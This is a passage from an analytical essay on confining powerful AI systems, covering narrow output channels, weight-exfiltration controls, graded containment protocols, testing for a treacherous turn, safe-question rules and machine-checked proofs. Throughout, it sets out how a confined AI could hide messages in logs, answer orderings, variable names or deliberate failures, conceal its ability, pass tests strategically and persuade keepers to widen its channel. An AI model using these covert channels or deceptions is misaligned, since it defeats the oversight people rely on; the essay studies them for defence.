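Moskowitz and Kang also calculated how much adding noise to a leaky channel slows down legitimate work. They considered a database that changes a record only if every user with a higher-level copy agrees. A user with secret information can signal a one to a user below by vetoing a change, and a zero by agreeing to it. The designers could blur the signal by making everyone veto at random some of the time. In their model, with 13 other users each vetoing 10 per cent of requests, the capacity falls from 1 bit per request to about 0.15. But when nobody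 is cheating, a user then needs nearly five attempts on average to change a record. With 20 per cent random vetoes, the capacity falls to about 0.03 bits and the user needs about 28 attempts.

Some protections sacrifice less usefulness than that. Moskowitz and Kang described the pump, a device that stores incoming messages and acknowledges them after partly random delays. It narrows the timing channel with little loss of performance, as long as the sender and the receiver work at roughly the same speed. Showing a confined AI's answers after a fixed wait also sacrifices little, because the keepers have no use for the timing. They can't alter the answer itself with so little loss. If they randomly changed some of the compound names before reading them, they would obstruct a malicious AI but also spoil an honest one's advice.

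### Harms that need trillions of bits

Rate limits work much better when the harm requires a lot of data. The clearest current example is the theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without its developer's safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "egress bandwidth controls" as part of the stronger protections, called ASL-3, that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief has to move an unusual amount of data or spend a long time moving it, and security systems can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deeply into its systems would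 find it very difficult to copy out the weights before anyone noticed.

A limit on the output rate can make stealing a model's weights hopeless and still let a persuasive argument through. Anthropic described the weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report, and two terabytes are 16 trillion bits. Copying that much would take under four and a half hours at a billion bits per second, 185 days at a million bits per second, and about 500,000 years at the Orange Book's 1 bit per second. At that slowest rate, a page of persuasive prose, which is about 2,750 bits, would take 46 minutes.

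The large size of the weights also makes the precise limit matter less. If a thief compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, stealing them would take 18 or 19 days instead of 185, and a security team would still have time to react. A harm that takes ten bits leaves no comparable margin.

Network limits don't cover every route, though. In its fuller report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic called egress control "experimental" and listed physical theft of devices among the attacks it had considered. It also said the protections' scope excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers that specifically target the company.

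Anthropic still listed the control in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The report covers the danger that the model itself might act against the company. Anthropic said its blocking measures, including egress limits, did not directly target that danger but would make some threats harder for the model to carry out.

Cutting the network connection would go further but make the AI somewhat less useful. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company was sceptical after early discussions that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In an update dated 19 October 2026, it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run some systems for operating its models in isolation in the near future.

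A confined AI that wanted a copy of itself outside could try to persuade someone with the right access to raise the output limit or carry the copy out on a drive. That request fits in a sentence, while sending the copy through the AI's answers would take 16 trillion bits. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, so persuading one person there should not be enough.

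## Communication opened in levels, and the pressure to open it further

Keepers can start with an output channel so narrow that it is nearly useless, watch what the AI does with it, and widen it if nothing goes wrong. Chalmers had this kind of sequence in mind for his virtual worlds. Keepers would observe the systems first, then communicate with them a little, and give them access to our world last. Yampolskiy turned the idea into a protocol.

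### A ladder of restrictions

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* summarises Yampolskiy's protocol, in which each higher security level further restricts what goes into the box and what comes out. The keepers begin at a high level and wait to see whether the AI is safe there for a given length of time. If it is, they reset it to its initial state and move down one level, repeating this until they reach the amount of communication they want.

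For the keepers with eight compounds, the output side of such a ladder might have five steps. The bit counts below are for one question, and every answer appears after the same fixed delay.

| What the keepers accept | Bits | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Nothing |
| The name of one compound | 3 | The first compound to test |
| All eight compounds in order | 15.3 | What to test next if the first one fails |
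| A page of explanation | about 2,750 | Reasons that they can check |
| A conversation of 20 pages | about 55,000 | Follow-up questions, and compounds nobody had listed |

The figure for the ordered list comes from the 40,320 ways to arrange eight names. The probability bound stops protecting against the one-in-a-trillion disaster after 40 bits of output. One name a day reaches that limit in two weeks, one ordered list a day reaches it by the third day, and prose reaches it after about 40 characters, less than a line. The bound can therefore justify moving from names to ordered lists for a small number of questions, but not moving to a page of explanation. For that, the keepers have to rely on what they have learned about the AI.

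The value of limiting input is harder to judge. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box* from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ranks three ways of controlling what an oracle knows. It puts resetting the AI after each run first, running it on nested virtual machines second, and limiting its input last, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question and its keepers couldn't tell how much they had given away. Chalmers, by contrast, thought that keeping information out was the key to the whole scheme. The disagreement arises partly because an oracle's keepers must at least ask it their question, whereas nobody has to ask the inhabitants of a virtual world anything.

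According to the same paper, resetting the AI stops certain kinds of long-term plan from developing. In Yampolskiy's protocol, it also means that an AI at a laxer level can't remember what it learned about its keepers at a stricter one. But the keepers remember the earlier levels, and they trust the system more at each new one.

An AI may not need a memory to take part in a plan that runs across several levels. Even if it can only name compounds, it can work out that it is probably at an early stage, and that good answers will lead the keepers to give a wider channel to a later copy with the same goals. This would matter to the AI only if it cared what the later copy achieved, which it probably would if it had goals about the outside world, but not if it cared only about its current answer.

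### Stricter rules for cleverer systems

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy tied the restrictions to the system's intelligence in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. They would forbid two-way conversation with a system above some level of intelligence. Above a higher level, they would have developers take care even with its log files, the records a program keeps of what it has done.

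An AI can send messages through a log file, even though the log looks harmless because nobody is talking to the AI. The AI's behaviour determines what the log records, so an AI that expects people to read the log can choose its behaviour to influence what they see. Suppose the log lists the eight compounds in the order in which the AI considered them. By choosing that order, the AI can send 15.3 bits, about five times as many as through its official answer. If the log records its reasoning in words, it may carry more than a page of prose. But the keepers need records like these to judge whether the AI is safe.

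The 2016 rule can also conflict with Yampolskiy's protocol, because it tightens the restrictions as the system becomes more capable, while his keepers loosen them as good experience accumulates. Keepers can follow both as long as the AI's ability stays the same while they loosen the restrictions. But if they replace the AI every year with a more capable version, their good experience is with the old version, and the new one may belong at a stricter level. A developer whose systems improved quickly might never get past the first few levels.

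*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also grades the system itself by its "escape potential". Conventional software is at level 0 and needs only ordinary security. Genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by variation and selection, are at level 1 because they may achieve a goal in unwanted ways. Level 2 systems deliberately try to hack their environment. The example in 2021 was advanced reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards. According to the paper, systems at levels 1 and 2 pose little risk of hostile escape but should be closely monitored, and indefinite confinement is impossible at level 3.

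Using such a scale to set the channel's width requires knowing the AI's level. This is easy to determine for a genetic algorithm but much harder for a system that can hide some of its ability. A level 3 system that did so might pass for level 2, and its keepers would then give it a wider channel than they should.

### Passing the test

Good behaviour at one level may be weak evidence of good behaviour at the next, even if the AI is hiding nothing. An AI that can only name compounds has no way to flatter, threaten or bargain. After a year of correct names, the keepers know that it is good at naming compounds, but they have no record of how it behaves in conversation.

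The record is even less informative if a hostile AI foresees the promotion. *The AGI Containment Problem* pointed out that an AI under test has a reason to want to pass. Some natural goals would also lead an AI to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something dangerous, so testing a system of human-level intelligence may itself be unsafe.

How much a clean record should reassure the keepers depends on how often a hostile AI would slip. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that their AI is hostile, and they ask it 300 questions without catching a bad answer. Assume that an honest AI would always pass. If a hostile one would give itself away on one question in 100, it had only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300, and the keepers can lower their estimate to about 1.2 per cent. If it would slip on one question in 10,000, it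 had a 97 per cent chance of passing, and they can lower their estimate only to 19.5 per cent. If it has the foresight never to slip until it gets the channel it wants, their estimate stays at 20 per cent, however long they wait.

Most of this evidence also comes through the channel the keepers are judging. While the AI can send only three bits, it can do little to influence their opinion of it, and they can check its answers in a laboratory. Once it can write a page, it can explain away a bad answer, and the explanation becomes part of the evidence. As the keepers open the channel further, the AI can manipulate the test more easily, and the consequences of a mistake get worse.

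Giving the AI wider access after good behaviour could teach it to please its keepers, just as training on human feedback can. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warned that such training also teaches an oracle social engineering, since it learns which responses earn rewards and builds a detailed model of the people who give them. Yampolskiy's reset removes what an individual AI has learned this way. But if the developers run several versions and promote whichever looks safest, the reset doesn't help, because they are selecting for looking safe.

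The same paper proposed a better test, in which the keepers check a random sample of the AI's answers. They ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time. They choose the sample after the AI has answered, because an AI that can deduce which questions they will check may answer those differently. They then check each answer in the sample exhaustively. A thousand checked answers would give a good estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, however many questions the keepers had asked.

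The estimate measures the error rate, which may be the wrong thing to measure. If a thousand randomly chosen answers are all correct, the keepers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the whole batch are wrong. But a hostile AI may need only one bad answer. If it hides one among 10,000 and the keepers check a thousand at random, they will miss it nine times out of ten. The sample also comes from questions asked at the current level, so, like any other record from that level, it is limited as evidence about a laxer level.

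Keepers can also set traps. They can leave something the AI wants, such as extra computing resources, within its reach, order it not to touch it, and see whether it obeys. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considered this important in the early development of an oracle but almost completely useless against a superintelligence. It compared the trap to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which is a worthwhile test only if Adam and Eve are too dumb to recognise it as one. A trap can therefore catch a disobedient AI that fails to recognise it, but an AI that leaves the bait alone may be either obedient or clever enough to spot the trap.

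Evidence from inside the machine would avoid some of these problems. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) looked for the moment when an AI decides to act against its owners, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". An AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision should be visible for a short time. Turchin, who credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with noticing this interval, estimated that it could be as short as a millisecond and wanted designs that made it as long as possible. He compared an alarm at that moment to the neutron detectors in a nuclear reactor, which trigger the release of the control rods as soon as the reaction starts to grow.

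The method works only if an observer can read the AI's thoughts, and Turchin noted in 2021 that the internal processes of most neural networks were opaque. It also assumes that the AI will at some point make a decision that the alarm can detect. An AI that came out of training with hostile goals and a habit of concealment might never go through an honest period, so there would be no such decision to detect.

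### Reasons to open the channel further

Yampolskiy tried to keep persuasion out of the box's daily operation. He wanted only unintelligent programs, with no option to release the AI, to supervise and interact with it. The AI couldn't persuade such a program, although it might find a flaw in it. But the levels make persuasion possible again, because someone has to decide when to move to the next one. An AI that could never convince a keeper to open the box might still convince them to accept an ordered list instead of a name, and later a short explanation.

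Keepers may want to open the channel further anyway, because at every step they can see what the next one would give them. If the first three compounds on an ordered list have failed, they might learn from a page of explanation whether the fourth is worth testing. They can estimate how many months that would save, but not how much harm the restriction prevents, because a year in which the box prevented a disaster looks the same as a year in which there was nothing to prevent.

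Competition makes waiting harder to justify. If the keepers spend six months at each of the first four steps, they reach open conversation after two years. By then, a rival that skipped those steps has had two years of conversation and whatever customers and discoveries came from it. The rival might be reckless, or might believe that its system is harmless. *The AGI Containment Problem* acknowledged that strict measures could be too burdensome for a project with competitors.

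Babcock's slides on containment, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), grade containment by how much its users will put up with. "Light" containment is for developers who have no working AGI yet and will use the software as long as it doesn't get in the way. "Medium" is for those willing to accept large but reasonable burdens while they test, and "heavy" is for those who require a provable guarantee. The slides describe asking a small number of multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy, and list it under "expensive strategies". It takes hardly any equipment, so the expense is the information the AI can't give its keepers. Turchin, discussing these levels, reported the expectation that limited resources would lead sensible researchers to choose medium containment.

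Commercial considerations also appear in developers' written rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework that sets access to a model according to how dangerous its abilities are. At the moderate threshold, security depends on how the developer plans to release the model. At the high threshold, only a core research team has access, with protections against hacking and against copying the model out. At the critical threshold, the developer limits access to a few experts but promises the protections only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The reviewers gave these measures 10 per cent for precision because the framework didn't explain how access would stay limited or what the protections included.

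That framework governs who can use a model and how hard the model is to steal, so it doesn't set levels of communication with a confined AI. But it follows the logic of the 2016 rule, since access narrows as the danger grows. It is relevant to the pressure argument because the developer attached the commercial exception to its most dangerous category and not to the one below.

Narrowing the channel again may be harder than widening it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warned that an oracle could become so important to the economy that people wouldn't dare to turn it off, whatever it did. They would also hesitate, though less, to narrow its channel. A laboratory that has reorganised its research around pages of explanation can't easily go back to three bits a day, so it might explain away a warning sign that would have stopped it a year earlier. Yampolskiy's protocol requires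 the keepers to check that each level is safe before they go on, but it offers little protection unless they are also willing to reverse a step after they have come to depend on it.

Even keepers who resist these pressures can control only their own machine. Turchin called boxing a local solution because other researchers may refuse to use it, out of negligence or malice. If a careful group keeps its AI at three bits while someone else connects a similar system to the internet, the careful group's box does nothing to stop the other system. The main reason for calling strict levels self-defeating is that keepers who use them get little benefit and have little influence over what everyone else builds. If they loosen the restrictions, they become more competitive but lose the safety those restrictions provided.

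### The case for an imperfect box

Defenders of confinement concede most of these weaknesses. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considered the objection that, if an oracle will inevitably talk or trick its way out, people should give up on boxes and put all their effort into preventing anyone from building general AI. The paper doubted that anybody could persuade the world to stop AI research, and called the objection too extreme because imperfect precautions can still be useful. A good physical box leaves social engineering as the AI's only way out, partly by keeping it away from manufacturing equipment, which would give it countless other ways to escape.

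The paper recommends simple barriers over sophisticated ones. An AI might hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light, but without limbs it can't kick down a wall. The same reasoning supports the stricter levels of communication. A simple program can enforce a rule that accepts only eight names, but enforcing a rule against manipulative explanations requires someone to read and judge them.

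The paper also argued that libertarians, communists and religious groups could all accept the same definition of a safe oracle, an AI that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Each group would want its own values built into an autonomous AI, and those values differ and take a great deal of description. The paper inferred that a safe oracle is much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Agreement on the definition may also help with competition, since rivals who disagree about almost everything else could adopt the same restrictions. But both parts of the definition are hard to specify. The paper observed that a rule about staying in the box has to permit waste heat from the computer but forbid the AI from building a laser to affect the outside world. Accuracy is also hard to define, because an oracle can mislead its keepers by choosing which true statements to make.

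Imperfect boxes look most useful for weaker systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* argues that people could get limited benefits even from a contained AGI if they secured the software and hardware and protected staff against social engineering. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes confinement as a tool for testing and for developing other safety properties, not as an ideal long-term solution. When Yampolskiy proposed his protocol, he already thought secure long-term confinement was unlikely and hoped only to give researchers a little more time. That time is valuable only if somebody uses it to find a better solution. If rivals use it to catch up without boxing their own systems, the careful group may gain very little.

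Turchin offered the most detailed defence, based on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. He collected more than 50 measures and arranged them in four layers. From the inside out, these are a design that fails safely, monitoring and limits on the AI's self-improvement, isolation from the outside world, and measures for stopping an AI that has escaped. He thought enough independent measures might hold a human-level AI with fairly high probability, but probably not a superintelligence. The box therefore has to be combined with limits that prevent the AI from becoming superintelligent.

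A boxed AI would also find some kinds of self-improvement hard to hide. Turchin gives the example of an AI that builds a model of itself, which would more than double its use of computing power. Its keepers could notice the increase without reading its output, so they have a reason to watch the machine as well as its answers. How reliable this evidence is depends on how well they know how much computing the AI's legitimate work requires.

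He also proposed limiting how many times the AI is used. Suppose each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error. Over 1,000 uses, the keepers have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. A self-driving car has to make billions of correct decisions, but a thousand answers might be enough for the few problems that require an AGI. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to about 37 per cent if a laxer level of communication raises the risk to 1 in 1,000 per use, or if the keepers ask 10,000 questions at the original risk.

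These figures assume that errors occur at random, as equipment failures roughly do. A hostile AI would choose when to act. It might answer 999 questions perfectly and use the last to attack, or it might attack on the first day its keepers accept a page of text. Turchin argued that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could answer a billion questions without being able to take over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be too dangerous to run even once. He admitted that IQ doesn't really extend in this way, and that nobody knows the level at which an AI becomes able to increase its own power easily. He suggested that somewhere below that level there may be a safe operating range in which the AI is useful but can't defeat its containment from the inside. Rationing and layered barriers make sense within that range, but above it they may only slow the AI down.

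Rationing uses also doesn't limit the size of each answer. To save on uses, Turchin suggested asking an oracle once for the code of a narrow, single-purpose AI that would search for life-extending drugs on its own. That counts as one use, but the program might be thousands of lines long. If the keepers couldn't check every line, they would be accepting something like the blueprint in Yudkowsky's example.

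## Limits on which questions may be asked

Keepers who limit how often they use an AI, or how long its answers can be, still have to decide what to ask it. The same "yes" can be harmless in answer to one question and let the AI out in answer to another. Two papers from 2012 proposed rules for the questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave general advice about which questions are less dangerous, while Yampolskiy defined a kind of question that he hoped would be safe.

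### Predictions, problems and a public vote

*Thinking inside the box* would forbid long conversations with no set purpose. In such a conversation the AI can raise its own subjects, see how the keepers react and adjust its next remark. A keeper who asks only which compound to test gives the AI one chance to influence her, while an afternoon of chat gives it hundreds, and it learns more about her as they talk.

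The paper also separates predictions, such as "What will this compound do to the tumour?", from problems, such as "How can we shrink the tumour?" Keepers who ask for a prediction supply the plan themselves and presumably understand it. If they pose a problem instead, the AI picks the plan from far more options than anyone could list, and it may meet the request in a way nobody wanted, such as by suggesting a compound that stops the tumour growing by killing the patient.

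Wording alone doesn't separate requests for predictions from requests for solutions. "What will medical textbooks in 2050 recommend for this tumour?" sounds like a request for a prediction, but the answer is a treatment. Keepers can also turn a problem into predictions by listing several plans, asking what each would lead to and choosing among them. The AI then can't suggest a plan they hadn't thought of, even though they may have consulted it to find one.

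Predictions can also give the AI influence. Suppose a government asks whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank next month, and publishes the answer. A "yes" might start the rush and a "no" might prevent it. Either answer would then be accurate, so the AI could choose the outcome without saying anything false. Other predictions are never tested. If the AI predicts that a compound will fail and the keepers drop it, they don't find out whether it would have worked.

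For problem-solving, the paper favors specific questions with answers that people can check and solutions that they can reverse. It contrasts a design for a better bulldozer with a plan for the world economy. Engineers can study the bulldozer's drawings, build one, test it and scrap it if it performs badly. Nobody can test a plan for the world economy this way. Its results would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of other events, and people who lost their savings might never recover them.

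Checking an AI's answer catches the faults that engineers think to look for, and being able to reverse it, such as by scrapping the machine they built, limits the damage from faults they missed. But engineers can't unlearn what they learned from the answer. If the design for a bulldozer's engine also showed how to make a powerful explosive, they would still have that knowledge after scrapping the bulldozer.

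The paper also suggested publishing the list of questions in advance and putting it to a supermajority vote. Besides winning public consent, this fixes the list before the AI has answered anything, so its first answer can't influence the choice of the second question. It also makes it harder for one keeper to slip in a private request. However, follow-up questions would require another vote, so a laboratory that learned a compound was toxic couldn't immediately ask why. Voters might also struggle to judge the list, since a question about how a protein folds could help someone design either a drug or a poison.

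### Two cures and one bit

Yampolskiy proposed a stricter limit, under which keepers would ask only "safe questions" with restricted answers, because he thought open-ended questions invited social engineering. He defined a question as safe if a human could find the answer without help from a superintelligence. The permitted answers should also be equally likely to be correct, and experts could review a question before keepers asked it.

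In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer that she thinks are equally likely to work. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she has to decide which to try first.

Suppose that exactly one of them works and she can develop only one at a time. Without help, she has an even chance of finding the cure in three years and an even chance of needing six. The average wait is

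½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5 years.

With a correct answer she needs three years, so one bit saves her 1.5 years on average and at most three, if she would otherwise have started with the wrong cure. If the AI gives the right answer with probability *a*, the average wait is 6 − 3*a* years, so asking helps as long as the AI is right more than half the time. A scientist with enough money for two teams could develop both cures at once and finish in three years without the AI, so its bit is worth no more to her than the cost of the second team.

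Yampolskiy thought the question safe partly because a person could answer it unaided, so the AI would speed up progress without changing the outcome. He compared the AI to a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test. This agrees with the bound from random answers, since a coin would pick either cure half the time and the AI can at most double the chance of whatever follows. The answer also fits in a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy believed the protocol was verifiably secure against leaking information, even if the AI had read a full description of it.

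### What the conditions exclude, and what they let through

Taken literally, the rule excludes every question that only a superintelligence could answer, and those questions are much of the reason for wanting one. For example, the scientist may ask which of her two cures to try, but she may not ask for a cure that no human could have found.

The value of an AI that only saves time depends on how long people would need to find the answer themselves. If the keepers have 1,024 candidate cures, exactly one of which works, and each takes three years to test, finding it by testing them one at a time would take more than 1,500 years on average. Ten correct bits from the AI would identify the cure, leaving a single three-year test. This question is allowed because people could in principle answer it unaided, yet the AI's help would be enormously valuable.

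Stretching the definition that far makes it less protective, however. With no limit on time, people could search any finite list, so the rule would admit the question "Which page of English should we read next?", whose answer is a page of free prose. Only the requirement of a few, equally likely answers would still provide any protection.

Scientists usually have some reason to prefer one option, so requiring the options to be equally likely excludes many of their questions. When the question is only about which option to try first, these are mostly questions that the keepers have less need to ask. If a scientist is right to give one cure a 70 per cent chance and starts with that one, her average wait without help is 3.9 years, so a correct answer saves 0.9 years, compared with 1.5 when the cures are equally likely. At 95 per cent it saves about eight weeks. The rule is more limiting when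 the keepers want to know about something unlikely but important, such as whether a drug that seems harmless has a rare and fatal side effect.

The claim that the AI can't change the outcome is harder to defend. Even if the world eventually gets the same cure, a three-year delay affects who lives to receive it. If both cures might work, the AI's answer may decide which one the world adopts. Two cures that the scientist thinks are equally likely to work may not be equally good to have. One might be a cheap pill and the other an engineered virus, and a laboratory that spent three years on the virus would learn a good deal about making other viruses. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that an AI restricted to a few possible answers can still push human development in a particular direction. After a hundred questions with two possible answers each, the AI has chosen one of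 2^100 possible courses of research, and experts who reviewed the questions one at a time could have approved them all.

Reviewers may also be tempted to relax this rule to open the channel further. After several successful cures, they might accept a question with odds of 60 to 40, then one with a third option, then one that allows a sentence of explanation. Yampolskiy's claim of security applies to answers to questions that meet his conditions, and doesn't cover changes in what the experts will call safe. The experts presumably want the cures as much as anyone. The rule might last longer under a public vote than under a small panel, if only because a vote is much harder to organise.

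### What a question tells the AI

Neither proposal prevents the keepers from giving away information through their questions. An AI could learn from the question about the two cures that cancer exists, that its keepers can develop drugs but need years to do it, and that they can't tell which of these two will work. The next question may reveal whether they took its advice. A list drawn up for a public vote would reveal even more, since it would show the AI what a whole society most wanted to know and couldn't find out.

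*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* uses Kolmogorov complexity to explain why keepers can't measure how much information their questions give away. The Kolmogorov complexity of a message is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In a scheme due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, an idealised reasoner starts by treating explanations with shorter programs as more probable, then revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. No program can compute the probabilities exactly, but a superintelligence would approximate them better than its keepers, and could therefore draw conclusions from a question that they had no way to foresee. According to the paper, nobody can say anything definite about the amount given away, except in certain closed situations.

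Information that the questions reveal about the AI's keepers matters less if the output is very narrow. For example, an AI asked to choose between two cures can still only pick one of them, even if it has worked out its keepers' names and worst fears.

Keeping an AI ignorant is also useful when its keepers have several AIs. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking each one the same question, preventing them from communicating, and comparing their answers. A lie then succeeds only if all the AIs tell the same one, which is unlikely if they have different aims and don't know one another's. The paper therefore counts this as one of the few cases where limiting input is useful.

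But the comparison works badly for questions with only two answers. The question about the two cures has only one wrong answer, so any two AIs that lie about it will agree. With 1,024 candidates, two AIs that each picked a wrong name at random would agree only one time in 1,023. Shortening the list of answers reduces the AI's influence but also makes AIs that lie independently more likely to agree by chance.

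### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. Someone factoring 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn makes 22 unsuccessful divisions before reaching 83, but could confirm the answer "83 × 97" with one multiplication. If the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, no published method for ordinary computers will find those primes in a reasonable time, but a laptop can still check them almost instantly. The AI also has little choice over its answer, because only one pair of factors is correct and it can either give that pair or fail.

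Mathematical proofs offer the same advantage for a much wider range of questions. A formal proof is written in an artificial language with exact rules. A program called a checker accepts each line only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. For instance, if a proof contains "*A*" and "if *A* then *B*", the next line may be "*B*". Finding the proof of a hard theorem might take a superintelligence, but checking it is mechanical. The core of a checker can be small enough for a person to read in full, and the checker has no hopes or fears that an AI could exploit.

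This gives defenders of confinement a way around Yampolskiy's condition. Keepers don't have to be able to find the answer themselves, so long as they can verify it. They could ask for the proof of a conjecture that no one had managed to prove in a century, and let no human read anything the AI wrote until the checker had accepted it.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, saw the beginnings of such an arrangement in existing software. They considered computer algebra systems, which can solve equations and simplify formulas, to be primitive oracles for mathematics. Theorem provers help people construct proofs in which the software can verify every step, but writing such a proof was often harder than doing the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. Sarma and Hay recommended work on combining the two kinds of software, so that mathematical software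 could calculate efficiently and justify its results.

Sarma and Hay were concerned about flaws in mathematical software. A computer algebra system that always simplified √(*x*²) to *x*, for example, would be wrong whenever *x* was negative. They thought faults like this were not inherently risky in a program that did only mathematics. But a more general AI that included such a program might exploit the faults to manipulate its user, or give hard-to-verify answers that advanced a plan the user didn't know about. They limited their proposal to mathematics and did not claim that it would work for oracles in general.

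The method also has practical uses, since engineers already use theorem provers on software and hardware in which a mistake would be very expensive. Keepers could write an exact specification for a program and accept the AI's code only with a proof that it met the specification. This would be much better than accepting thousands of lines of code that nobody could check, but safety would still depend on how complete the specification was. A program that provably sorts a list correctly may also send a copy of the list somewhere else, unless the keepers thought to forbid it.

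Few of the questions that people care about most are so easy to check.

| Question | How people check the answer | What a wrong answer costs if they act on it |
|---|---|---|
| What are the factors of 8,051? | One multiplication | Almost nothing |
| Can you prove this exact statement? | A checker reads the proof | Some computing time |
| Which of eight compounds slows the tumour? | One laboratory test | The test |
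| Which of two cures should we develop first? | Three years of development | Three years |
| How can we build a better bulldozer? | Inspection and trials | A machine, or perhaps an accident |
| How should we reform the world economy? | Years of disputed evidence | Possibly losses that nobody can repair |

People can finish checking the proof before they act on it, but they can check the cures only by trying them, and even then the effect on the economy may be unclear.

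### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that people are better off knowing it. If the keepers ask for "any important new theorem", the AI can choose among a vast number of true ones. It might choose one that gives a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would let whoever had it break some widely used encryption. So the keepers should write the exact statement themselves.

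Even when the questions are restricted, the AI can decide whether to succeed. Suppose its keepers give it 4,000 statements to prove, and it could prove all of them. By deliberately failing at some, it could produce any of 2^4,000 patterns of success and failure. Such a pattern carries 4,000 bits, more information than a page of English. The keepers probably wouldn't decode a message from it. But an AI that solved the problems in one field and held back in another could affect where people did research for years afterwards, without making a false statement.

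The text of the proof carries information too. If a proof has 20 variables and the AI may pick their names from a list of 1,000, the names can carry about 199 bits. Ten intermediate results that it may put in any order add nearly 22 more. A program can rename the variables and sort the results before anybody sees the proof, but many lines of reasoning may lead to the same theorem, and the AI still chooses among them. The keepers could avoid this by keeping only the one bit that records whether the proof passed, but they would then know that the theorem was true without knowing why.

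The checker itself might have a flaw. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an AI that got the checker to accept a contradiction could "prove" any statement. The checker HOL Zero was designed to be small and easy to verify, and its makers offered $100 to anyone who found a fault that let it accept something false. A reward of that size attracts careful volunteers, but their results are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would find. Running the proof through several checkers written by different people is probably safer, since the AI would need a single text that exploits a flaw in every one.

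The keepers' formal statement also might not mean what they think it means. A mistake in one definition can turn a famous conjecture into something trivial, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the trivial version.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

In 2026 OpenAI published a large amount of mathematics produced by unreleased models. The releases show how well people can check an AI's answers when the answers arrive in bulk, although OpenAI wasn't testing a confined AI and most of the material was far longer than a strict keeper would allow.

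In February, OpenAI attempted ten research problems with ordinary written proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that the proofs' correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Lean uses the word "sorry" to mark an unproved step, and Quartz (2026) reported that the word did not appear in the files.

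The release of 6 October was much larger. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it had 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. This time only about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI promised to add more, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same figure in late November.

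OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others to address problems in their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean should reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, but it can't detect a bad citation or an extra hypothesis that makes a theorem weaker than the one people wanted.

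Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or repairable. He also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was most concerned about the majority that had no Lean version. These faults are not evidence of manipulation, but they suggest that keepers who accept answers faster than they can formalise them will soon be taking most answers on trust.

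A formal version doesn't always settle the matter either. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof alongside the written paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported Hansen's view that the Lean code probably does represent a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to a keeper because the checker had approved the Lean code but not the paper that people were reading to follow the argument.

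Keepers could close that gap by discarding the paper, but mathematicians would lose much of what they wanted, because they read proofs to learn methods and find out why a result holds. Many already found the manuscripts hard to use. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A clearer explanation would make the result more useful but would also mean more unchecked prose from the AI. The tradeoff that the checker seemed to remove therefore returns when people want to understand the answer.

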